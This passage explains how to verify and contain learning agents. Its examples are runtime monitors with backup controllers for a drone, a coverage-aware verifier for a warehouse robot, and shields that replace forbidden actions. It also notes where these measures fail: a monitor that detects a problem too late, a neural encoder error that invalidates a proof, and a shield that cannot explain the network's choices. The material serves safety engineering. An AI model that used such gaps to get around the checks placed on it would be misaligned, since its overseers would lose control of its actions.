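With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is 82% for 200 steps but only 37% for 1,000. To reach 99.9% for 1,000 steps, $\epsilon$ must be about one in a million. Someone also has to justify that value of $\epsilon$ for situations that may not resemble the data.

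A monitor can check the model during operation. When the drone descends from 60 metres, the model allows any result from 53 to 57. A reading of 52 means the wind has exceeded its limit, and the drone can switch to a backup controller that only climbs. It needs a backup because shutting down the main controller in flight, or in a moving car, would itself be dangerous.

The monitor can still detect the wind too late. If the drone descends from 57 metres to 49, it has already broken the limit by the time a reading reveals the strong wind. The engineer therefore needs a margin above the limit as well as a monitor, and a backup that works when the original assumptions fail.

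*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) is a research proposal for updating the guarantee as the agent learns. In one example, a warehouse robot trained in the main corridor finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts there. A verifier that tracks how well the data cover each area would mark the shortcut as uncertified. According to Delgrange, current methods for verifying agents while they learn need an accurate model of the dangers, need fully known dynamics, or don't scale to large problems.

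### A readable core in a neural agent

Even a correct proof about a symbolic model covers only part of an agent that also uses neural networks. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) divides the life cycle of such an agent into six stages, from collecting observations to updating the model. Transition rules belong to only one of these stages, but errors at any stage can lead to unsafe decisions.

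The encoder is the hardest part to cover with a safety proof. If the neural network encoder in Andreoni and colleagues' agent misses a patch of lava in the first image, the exact rules can correctly show that a route is safe in the imagined room even though the real route crosses the lava.

Suppose the drone estimates its altitude from camera images. If the estimate is never more than 3 metres too high, the engineer can raise the limits for descending and level flight by 3 metres, and the proof still holds. But an image network's estimate can be wrong by any amount in an unusual scene, such as fog over snow, and nobody could discover this by reading the altitude equation.

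A neural policy is easier to contain. Engineers can add a shield, a program that checks each proposed action and replaces any that the rule forbids. With accurate altitude readings and wind within its limits, the drone would then stay above 50 metres whatever its policy proposed. König and colleagues point out that the shield must itself be provably safe and stay in place for as long as the agent operates. The shield also doesn't explain why the network chose one permitted action over another.

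Errors in neural forecasts can also make a correction to a readable reward ineffective. In Bewley and colleagues' agent, an engineer could make the tree's penalty for flying below the altitude limit ten times larger, but the planner would still not apply it to a descent that the networks wrongly predict will end above that limit.
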